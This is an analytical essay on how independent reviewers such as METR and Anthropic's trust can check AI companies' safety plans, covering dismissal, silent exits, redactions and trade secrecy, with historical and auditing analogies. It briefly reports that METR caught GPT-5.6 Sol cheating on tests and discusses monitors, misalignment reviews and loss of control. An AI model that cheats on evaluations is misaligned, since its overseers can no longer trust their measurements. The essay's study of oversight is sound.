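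The trust's power to stop a release is harder to establish. Its clearest authority is over who sits on the board, so trustees who objected to a release might have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to act. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes the February version of the policy, describes a more direct role. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it would add little to the risk from other developers, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a say on one of the most questionable arguments for releasing a dangerous model, that somebody else would do it anyway. But GovAI describes only approval of the report, not a separate vote on the release.

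Anthropic's trust may have stronger powers that outsiders can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release.

The trust has two weaknesses as a commissioner of reviews. First, its powers over them come from a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary and revised four times between February and July. The second weakness is the trustees' background. The lawyers who helped to design the trust described it, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), as a group of experts in AI and ethics. In late October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security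 think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A commissioner need not be an expert. Ford was not an expert on Soviet missiles, but his advisory board included the weapons physicist Edward Teller. Trustees without their own technical staff would depend on the reviewer, or on the company, to explain what a finding means.

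When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a company owned by the seven co-founders received a single share with 50.1% of the vote in most stockholder votes, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The founders include the chief executive and the president, so they could easily commission a review, read it in full and cancel a release. For the same reason, they can't serve as a check on the plan's author. Founder control may help safety by preventing impatient shareholders from forcing an early release, but it also prevents shareholders from making the founders hold a model back.

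### Internal auditors and investors

Most large companies also have internal auditors, employees who check whether the business follows its own rules and who often report to the board as well as to management. They are well placed to see files that no outsider would get. Anthropic, for instance, plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by its own staff. An auditor with those logs could test a promise in a safety plan much more thoroughly than an outsider could in six weeks. But auditors work for the company they audit, and they normally report problems for others to fix. If they found that a model's safeguards were not working, the chief executive or the board would still have to agree to delay the release.

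Anthropic's investors may have a motive to demand an independent check because their money is at risk, but they have little formal power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Holders of another class of stock, including Amazon and Google, have no votes except where the law requires them. These share terms don't give an investor the right to read an unredacted safety review.

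A large investor could still make an outside review a condition of providing new money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it did not need cash urgently, but it had also promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power and will need more cash. At OpenAI in 2023, investors used their influence to bring the chief executive back. Shareholders who expect to profit from a model are unlikely to be the first to ask the company to delay it.

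### Israel's warnings before October 2023

Unlike these companies, a military hierarchy has someone who can commission a review. Israel's army has had a devil's advocate office since the intelligence failure of 1973, and the office has access to the commanders and politicians who decide how to respond to a threat. In the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the head of the office reportedly told them that their basic assumption about Hamas was wrong.

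According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the officer argued in notes sent out on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made the same case in person, in a speech at a yearly strategic assessment session on 26 September and in a regular debate that the military intelligence chief heard on 27 September. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza.

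The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, states that senior officials ignored both papers and that the office had shrunk to a handful of staff. The evidence for the warnings is weaker than this account suggests. The Times of Israel relayed a report by the television station Channel 12, which quoted a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, almost two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right.

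He reportedly foresaw a confrontation and gave strategic reasons for it, but the report mentions no date, target or plan for thousands of fighters to cross the border. A commander who accepted every word would have had good reason to doubt that Hamas was deterred, but would not have known what to prepare for or when. Some recipients may also have read the notes carefully and disagreed, so it is much clearer that the recipients did not act on the warning than that they ignored it.

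People also expect a devil's advocate to object, so the objection alone is weak evidence that an assessment is wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that such an office writes a contrary paper on 80% of the assessments that are right and 90% of those that are wrong. A commander who thought an assessment had a 5% chance of being wrong should raise that to only about 5.6% after learning that the office objected. The paper's value is almost entirely in its arguments, and a busy commander who has learned to expect an objection may not read them.

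More detailed warnings did no better. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wrote to senior intelligence officers that a Hamas plan was no longer just on paper. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant did not belong to the devil's advocate office, though commentators sometimes treat the two episodes as one. In both cases, the warning reached officers with some power to respond but changed too little.

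A chain of command therefore gives a reviewer someone with power to report to, but it can't guarantee that this person will pay attention. The rules for Team B partly addressed this by requiring the agencies' analysts to answer the outsiders in writing and the heads of the agencies to discuss both versions. The reports about the Israeli office describe no similar duty to reply. OpenAI's committee, or any board, could already impose one on management.

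## What happens to findings when the reviewed body can dismiss the reviewer?

A duty to reply to findings helps only if the review lasts long enough to produce some. A company can usually dismiss a reviewer it invited, and it can do so in several ways that affect the findings differently.

The most direct way for a company to dismiss a reviewer is to end the contract before the review is finished. The reviewer then has incomplete results and may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement. A company can also decline to renew the contract once it expires. By then the findings exist and may already be public, so it is too late to suppress them. But the prospect of non-renewal affects the review while it is under way, because a reviewer who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be gentle.

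Narrowing a review's scope is harder for outsiders to notice than dismissing the reviewer. The company keeps the reviewer but asks about only one section of the plan, or only about the models it sells and not those its staff use internally. The review can be honest and thorough and still miss the main problem. A company can also withdraw access. The reviewer can then write about what it has already seen, but it can't examine the next model before release. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so access is the main thing a company can take away from it.

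In a silent exit, a company leaves the review before publication and nobody tells the public that it took part. A company that negotiates this option in advance avoids the questions it would face about its reasons if it ended the review openly.

### The terms METR accepted in 2026

METR has described such terms in unusual detail. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

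According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could leave the review silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without any mention.

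METR also held back voluntarily. It set what it calls a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

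A careful editor would cut a weak claim that had little to do with the main question. The cuts would be a problem if METR applied this standard only to unflattering claims, because a series of deletions that are each easy to defend can make a report too favorable. Readers can't tell whether this happened without seeing what METR removed.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response. METR rightly describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to approve its reports. But a company could still read its private report, see that the findings were bad and leave without the public being told, which came close to a veto. The four named companies stayed, but the public would not know if a fifth had joined and then left.

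METR had a reasonable argument for letting companies withdraw, since they may be more willing to try an unfamiliar process if they can leave without embarrassment. In this pilot, METR got more direct access to non-public information than in its previous engagements. METR stands by its conclusions, but it also states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose.

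OpenAI had more formal control over METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not judge conclusions about safety. METR reports that it changed no conclusions, and the published text included the unflattering finding that, in its standard test setup, METR had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had evaluated.

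OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR pointed this out and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An informal understanding is weakest when a finding threatens an important release, because the company then has the most reason to use that right.

Anthropic could veto the whole of METR's October review of the company's argument about misalignment. This was an even broader right than OpenAI's, because METR had remained free to publish the parts of the OpenAI evaluation that relied only on public information. Anthropic did not use the veto. Jurkovic and colleagues report that nothing was redacted and that they changed no conclusions during the company's check, although they made minor wording changes and improved part of their methodology.

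An unused veto is weak evidence of a company's tolerance, particularly when the reviewers agree with its overall conclusion. METR's May review is better evidence. In it, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see the criticism as it stood before the company had responded. An appendix explained the differences. METR did not lose its access over the criticism either. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. For its November review, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights.

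In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR staff have the kind of social ties to AI companies that would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

Gyges is right that Anthropic can take back what it gave voluntarily, but a company that dismissed a well-known reviewer after a critical report would have to explain itself to customers, journalists and shareholders. The prospect of embarrassment gives METR some protection. An obscure reviewer has much less of it, and even a well-known one loses it if nobody notices that the reviewer has gone.

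### What silence tells the public

Some invented figures illustrate how much information can be lost when a company can dismiss its reviewer. Suppose that one safety plan in five is unsound, and that a reviewer objects to 80% of unsound plans and 10% of sound ones. A reviewer who examined 1,000 plans would object to 160 of the 200 unsound plans and 80 of the 800 sound ones, so a plan that drew an objection would have about a 67% chance of being unsound (160 out of 240). The reviewer would approve the other 760 plans, of which 40, or about 5%, would be unsound.

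If the reviewer fears dismissal and objects to only half as many unsound plans as before, it approves 120 unsound plans along with 720 sound ones. The chance that a plan is unsound after a favourable report rises from 5% to 14%. The reviewer has changed only 80 of its 1,000 verdicts, and readers could not detect the change from any individual report. Those who do not know about the fear will still assume that the risk after a favourable report is 5%.

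Silent exit keeps objections from the public even if the reviewer does not fear dismissal. Suppose the reviewer objects as often as it did at first, but half of all firms never commission a review. Of the 500 plans reviewed, the reviewer objects to 120. Three quarters of those objections end in a silent exit, so 90 firms leave and the public learns of only 30 objections.

| What the public sees | Number of plans | Unsound plans | Chance of being unsound |
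|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable review | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| An objection | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Nothing | 590 | 160 | 27% |

When no review of a plan is published, the chance that the plan is unsound is only 27%, not much more than the 20% a reader would have assumed beforehand, because the public can't tell the 90 firms that left after an objection from the 500 that never had a review. The published record also overstates how often the reviewer approved plans. Of the 410 public reviews, 93% are favourable, although the reviewer approved only 76% of the plans it examined.

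If a firm had to announce its exit, even without giving a reason, the announcement would raise the estimated chance that its plan was unsound from 27% to 67%. This assumes that firms leave only after an objection, but some would leave for innocent reasons, such as a budget cut. If one in twenty firms with a favourable review also left, the estimate after an announced exit would be 56%, still about twice the original 27%.

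Silence would also be stronger evidence of an unsound plan if reviews were common. If nine firms in ten commissioned one and the other assumptions stayed the same, a silent firm's plan would have a 49% chance of being unsound. A firm can hide a bad review most easily when many of its competitors have not been reviewed.

The example assumes that firms that avoid review have plans as good as other firms' plans. If careless firms are more likely to avoid review, silence is a worse sign than these figures suggest. The example also assumes that fear halves the objections to unsound plans. Nobody has measured this effect among reviewers of AI companies, but economists have measured something similar among pollution auditors in India.

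### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. A factory chooses and pays its own auditor under the usual system, which the state's High Court introduced in 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which factories shopped around for favourable reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

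The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Its rules required audit teams to get a new certificate from the regulator every two years and barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the factory still chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work.

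Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they put a randomly chosen half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor. The auditor's pay came from a central pool, not from the factory. In the first year, every auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the results. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the original visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

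The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories still audited under the old rules, to check the reporting there. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, with 73% of their particulate readings between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

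Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported about 85% of readings as within the limit in total, so roughly a third of those were actually over it. A favourable report from these auditors was therefore much weaker evidence than one from the frightened reviewer in the invented example.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply because better auditors had joined the experiment.

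The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues believe the factories expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports and to act on them. The regulator was known to do so, having cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the sample in the year before the experiment. Truthful reports might have had much less effect if the regulator had usually ignored violations.

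Some false reporting continued under the new rules. 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks at the same group of factories.

The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the factories' power to dismiss their auditors, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without back-checks leaves room for bribes, and back-checks do little if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor next year. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the comparison was not randomised.

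Gujarat's auditors and METR both need the reviewed firm's consent to come back. The Gujarat results are good evidence that this need can distort what reviewers report, but they are a poor guide to how large the distortion would be at an AI company. Many of Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read, while METR takes no fee and has publicly criticised companies that give it access. The results do not imply that METR or any other AI reviewer invents its findings.

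Parts of the remedy would also be hard to copy. A second team can measure the dust from the same chimney ten days later, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model has hidden aims, so a mismatch would not prove that either had softened a finding. Random assignment needs a reasonable supply of reviewers. The experiment had 42 audit firms to observe in its first year, whereas only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. Central payment looks easier, but paying a reviewer like METR would not be enough, because the fund would also have to guarantee access.

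### How American companies part with their auditors

American law takes a milder approach to financial auditors. Companies still choose and pay them, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors at each listed company to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. A chief executive who wants to punish an auditor for an awkward finding therefore has to persuade directors who are not part of management.

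The company must also tell the public when an auditor leaves, by filing a notice within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to announce important events to investors. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must state whether the auditor was fired, resigned or declined to stand for reappointment. It must also disclose whether the audit committee or the board recommended or approved the change. The notice covers any adverse or qualified opinions from the past two financial years and any serious disagreements with the auditor in that time.

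The auditor then gets a chance to contradict the company. According to guidance from the SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, the company must ask its former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account of the reasons for the change. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too.

An AI company with publicly traded shares must file a notice under Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K if it replaces the accountants who certify its financial statements. Item 4.01 does not apply to the people who review its risk reports. A similar notice for them would not need to contain trade secrets. It could include the date, who ended the review, whether the two sides had disagreed, and a letter from the reviewer. If they had disagreed about a dangerous capability, the notice could disclose the disagreement without the technical details.

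Even with a public notice, the company can still dismiss the reviewer and choose a more agreeable successor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, which did not become law. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough, since factories there had to change auditors every three years and could still find lenient ones.

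### When governments dismissed their advisers

Governments also dismiss independent advisers. In May 1977, about five months after Team B finished its work, President Carter abolished the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had pressed for the exercise. He said other bodies could do the board's job. As a new president, he might have dropped a panel of his predecessors' appointees anyway, so it is difficult to show that Team B was the cause.

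The abolition came too late to affect Team B's findings, which had already gone to their readers. But the board could no longer ask for another rival estimate, and President Reagan did not revive the board until 1981. In this respect the episode resembles a company's decision not to renew a reviewer's contract. It differs in that President Carter made the decision, not the CIA, whose work the board had criticised.

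The Pentagon's treatment of JASON is closer to what an AI company can do. JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the US government on technical and defence questions since about 1960. The Pentagon was its main sponsor and ran many of the programmes it examined. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped sponsoring the group after JASON refused to accept new members the agency had picked. Another Pentagon office took over. In March 2019 the Pentagon decided to let the contract end, saying it wanted to save money.

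Representative Jim Cooper made the 2019 decision public at a congressional hearing that April. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, then arranged its own contract to keep JASON going. A government has many departments, and one may want advice that another has stopped paying for. If Anthropic dismissed METR, OpenAI could hire it but could not give it access to Anthropic's models or records.

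In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, removed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. In April the Council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members. Gabbard's office said the removals were part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence. Critics thought she was punishing the two officials for an unwelcome judgment.

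Collins and Langan-Riekhof led the body that writes the estimates, so they were not outside reviewers. The nearest equivalent to their removal at an AI company would be firing the head of the team that drafts the risk report. The removal is still relevant because analysts who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after an unwelcome finding may soften their next one, much as a reviewer who fears dismissal would.

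Governments, like companies, can therefore dismiss their critics. The American government's advantage in these cases was that information could reach the public. Carter abolished his board by a published executive order, and Cooper could question officials about JASON in public. The Council's assessment of Venezuela became public through a freedom of information request about a week before Gabbard removed its leaders. None of these routes is automatically available for a private company's safety review.

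These are only the dismissals that became known. If officials cancelled a secret review of a secret estimate, the public would not find out, as with a silent exit. Officials can also weaken a reviewer without dismissing anyone. Israel may have done this when its devil's advocate office reportedly shrank to a handful of staff.

An AI company's reviewer has one advantage over a government's because it can still test public models after being dismissed. A dismissed intelligence official loses access to the secret evidence and can't lawfully publish what was in it. METR would also lose access to internal records if Anthropic dismissed it, and confidentiality terms might cover what it had already seen. But METR has occasionally tested models after their public release without the developer's involvement, and it could do the same with a new Anthropic model and publish the results.

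## What does commercial secrecy keep from reviewers and from the public?

A reviewer who keeps the job and the access still has to get the findings to someone who can use them. This may be easier for a government's reviewer, even though governments hold far more secrets than AI companies, because the people with power over the agencies can usually read the same secrets.

Officials classify information when they think its disclosure would damage national security, and then clear certain people to read it, including the author's superiors. Team B could show its evidence to the national security assistant, who was cleared to read it and worked for the president, who was in charge of the CIA.

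In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner chooses who may see it. An AI company may share it with some of its staff and with outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement. A reviewer who signs one can read nearly everything and still not be allowed to show the full report to anyone with authority over the company.

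Classification can mislead the public just as badly. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons alongside the secret estimate. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the public paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments by leaving out their caveats. The committee could establish this because it had both versions. METR also had both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it told the public about the missing "plausible" within about three months, much faster than the committee. But Congress could rewrite the law governing the agencies, as it did in December 2004, while METR could do no more than publish what Anthropic allowed.

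### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic's records but could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic had invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time positions, was at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed employees about fifteen times. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

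The records covered headcount, how staff used AI, and the computing power used for each kind of training. METR also saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, roughly those with clear instructions and a checkable result. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. At twice the speed, the progress made in those nineteen months would take nine and a half. It would take more than fourteen months at 1.3 times the speed and just over six at three times.

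The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports figures showing that the answer depends a good deal on how one analyses the index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
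| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times |

METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

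A reader with only these numbers could reasonably settle on 1.4 or 2.5. METR settled on about two, partly because of evidence the reader can't see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

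*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is anything, such as a shortage of computing power, that would keep research from getting much faster however good the AI became. METR reported seeing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding may matter more than the estimate of current speed because it concerns what happens next, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

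METR remarked that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than it would like. It describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and says its own researchers and Anthropic's are both significantly uncertain about it. Evidence of this kind benefits most from a second reader, whereas a single clear measurement would require readers to trust only that METR had copied it correctly. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but readers can't tell how much of the redacted evidence pointed the other way.

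METR's access still gave the public information it could not have worked out for itself. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic allowed METR to use the scores of unreleased models, and those scores make that argument very hard to maintain.

### What METR could say about the gaps

The terms were also better than those of METR's pilot in February and March. This time METR could say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, but readers know that the public case is incomplete and roughly where the gaps are.

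METR had done something similar in March, when it read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and summarized in its review what Anthropic was removing from the public version.

A report with no redactions can be as incomplete as a redacted one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey that METR criticised. Anthropic summarised the survey's results in the report. METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave out the underlying material. A reviewer who checks only the redactions will miss evidence that the company never put in the report.

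### A request from the House of Commons

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the assessment. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The company called this a trade-off that it continues to assess.

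Byrne answered the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

This second request is harder to refuse, because rivals learn nothing from a document that the committee keeps confidential. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. It might also worry that legislatures in other countries, some of which have their own AI developers, would ask for the same thing. These risks are real but much smaller than the risks of publication, which are the only ones White's letter addresses.

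Even with the full report, the committee would not be in Ford's position, because it doesn't direct Anthropic's research and can't tell the company to slow down. But it could have its own advisers check whether METR's reading of the evidence was reasonable, which nobody outside METR and Anthropic is publicly known to have done. Mowshowitz would also like the US Congress to see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

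### The case for the redactions

Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy is serious. A rival that knew how much computing power the company uses for each kind of training, and what results it got, could copy the methods that worked and skip the experiments that failed. Publishing these details could therefore speed up AI research, so anyone who worries that the research is moving too fast should not want METR to publish them. This weakens, in this case, the common objection that trade secrecy protects a company's profits at the public's expense.

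Safety plans also contain information that could help someone steal or misuse a model. To show that its monitoring works, a company has to explain what the monitors look for and, if it is honest, what they miss.

A company that had to publish everything a reviewer saw would probably show the reviewer less. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. The choice may well have been between a detailed investigation that METR could publish little about and a superficial one that it could publish in full.

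Anthropic's position is weak because it decided by itself what to remove. Its agreement with METR let it redact any non-public information, whether or not publication would do harm. Facts that would help a competitor may also alarm customers or regulators, and Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares when METR published. Nothing suggests that the company used commercial secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. It let METR publish the finding that progress had roughly doubled, although investors may have liked that finding more than regulators did. But METR is the only outsider that could tell whether the redactions were broader than necessary, and it could not overrule them.

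Governments at least have a written rule against this abuse. The order on classified information that President Obama signed in 2009 barred officials from classifying anything to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment. It also let people with clearances challenge a classification they thought improper. Such rules are hard to enforce when the officials who made the error also decide what to classify. Still, a cleared reviewer who objects to a classification can cite a rule and has someone to complain to. METR would have had neither a rule nor anyone to complain to unless Anthropic had agreed to provide them.

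Secrets also become less sensitive over time. The CIA eventually declassified Team B's report, and historians could then compare it with what the Soviet Union was doing. An AI company could agree to release the evidence it had redacted after a year or two, when rivals would have little use for it. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, its methods should go out of date sooner too. A delayed release would come too late for decisions about current models, but it would show whether the reviewer's judgment had been good, which would help readers judge how far to trust the next heavily redacted report.

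### Cotra's argument for open evidence

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that a trustworthy verdict would not be enough. Cotra thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. People can't write such standards until they broadly agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. Even correct verdicts don't produce this agreement if the evidence behind them is hidden.

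Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that a reviewer such as METR is not lying about what it saw, but they should not also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. They can avoid relying on its judgment only if the reviewer publishes as much of its evidence as possible.

If the evidence were public, companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. The public documents they mainly rely on now are too vague for that. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do, could join the debate. Anyone could also judge the reviewers. If a reviewer published only a high-level conclusion, a company could hire a lenient one and few people would notice.

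Cotra, who works at METR, admits that reviewers will never achieve this completely. METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code METR used. Cotra still thought that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as METR's own staff. The November assessment falls well short of that standard. Outsiders can argue about whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better reading of the index, because METR published both, but they can't argue about the bottlenecks.

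The intelligence agencies are a partial counterexample to Cotra's argument. They have common standards for expressing likelihood and confidence, although the evidence behind most estimates is secret. They could develop these standards because many analysts, in agencies that don't answer to one another, read much of the same material and have the right to disagree in writing. Developing standards may therefore require many competent and independent readers, and publication is only the simplest way to get them.

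An AI company could get some of the benefit of publishing its redacted evidence by letting a second team of reviewers read it and say publicly whether they agree with METR. This would provide a check on METR, but other companies still wouldn't learn about safety methods they could use. Cotra writes that a private programme for sharing evidence between companies could in theory fix this, but that people have tried it and found it very difficult.

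### One reviewer with several companies' secrets

Sharing is difficult partly because the companies compete, which also complicates the reviewer's job. Team B served one government, whereas METR has worked inside Anthropic while holding confidential information from its competitors OpenAI, Google and Meta.

METR has described how it restricted access to AI developers' secrets as of February 2026. It sorted information into six levels of confidentiality. It gave each unreleased model it received from a developer an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff used even in private conversations where both people knew which company it meant. Only the researchers evaluating a model could see its output. New employees practised answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR kept a log of slips and near-misses.

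METR staff could publicly discuss specific points about a company if public information supported them, but METR asked them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company was close to a certain ability. Even confirming that METR did not have access to something could give information away.

These precautions make it safer for companies to open their files, but they lower the quality of a review. The barriers between projects can keep a draft from a colleague who has studied a similar problem at another company and may be the best person to spot a mistake. A reviewer that discovers at one company that a certain kind of monitor fails can look for the same fault at the next, but may not be able to explain why it is looking. It also can't simply warn a third company that relies on the same design. The public report on METR's pilot was one way to share such lessons, since it pooled them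 from four companies and let the companies remove their names.

Competition law is another reason for caution, because rivals that exchange plans through a shared adviser can break the law just as they can by exchanging them directly. The main concern is information that would help companies coordinate their prices, output or product launches. A warning that a monitor has a flaw is unlikely to do that. News that a competitor intends to delay its next model by two months could, because a company that learned this might delay its own without falling behind. This is awkward for a safety reviewer, since the same news would make a developer under pressure to release more willing to wait.

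A stock market listing makes some findings market-sensitive. Investors would want to know if a listed company will have to delay an important model, or has crossed a threshold that restricts its work. American law forbids a reviewer's staff who learn this to trade on it or pass it to somebody who will. The company may share the information with a reviewer who promises confidentiality, but its lawyers have another reason to control when the findings appear and how much draft text circulates beforehand. METR had already identified forecasting on public prediction markets, where people bet on events, as one way its staff might reveal what they know.

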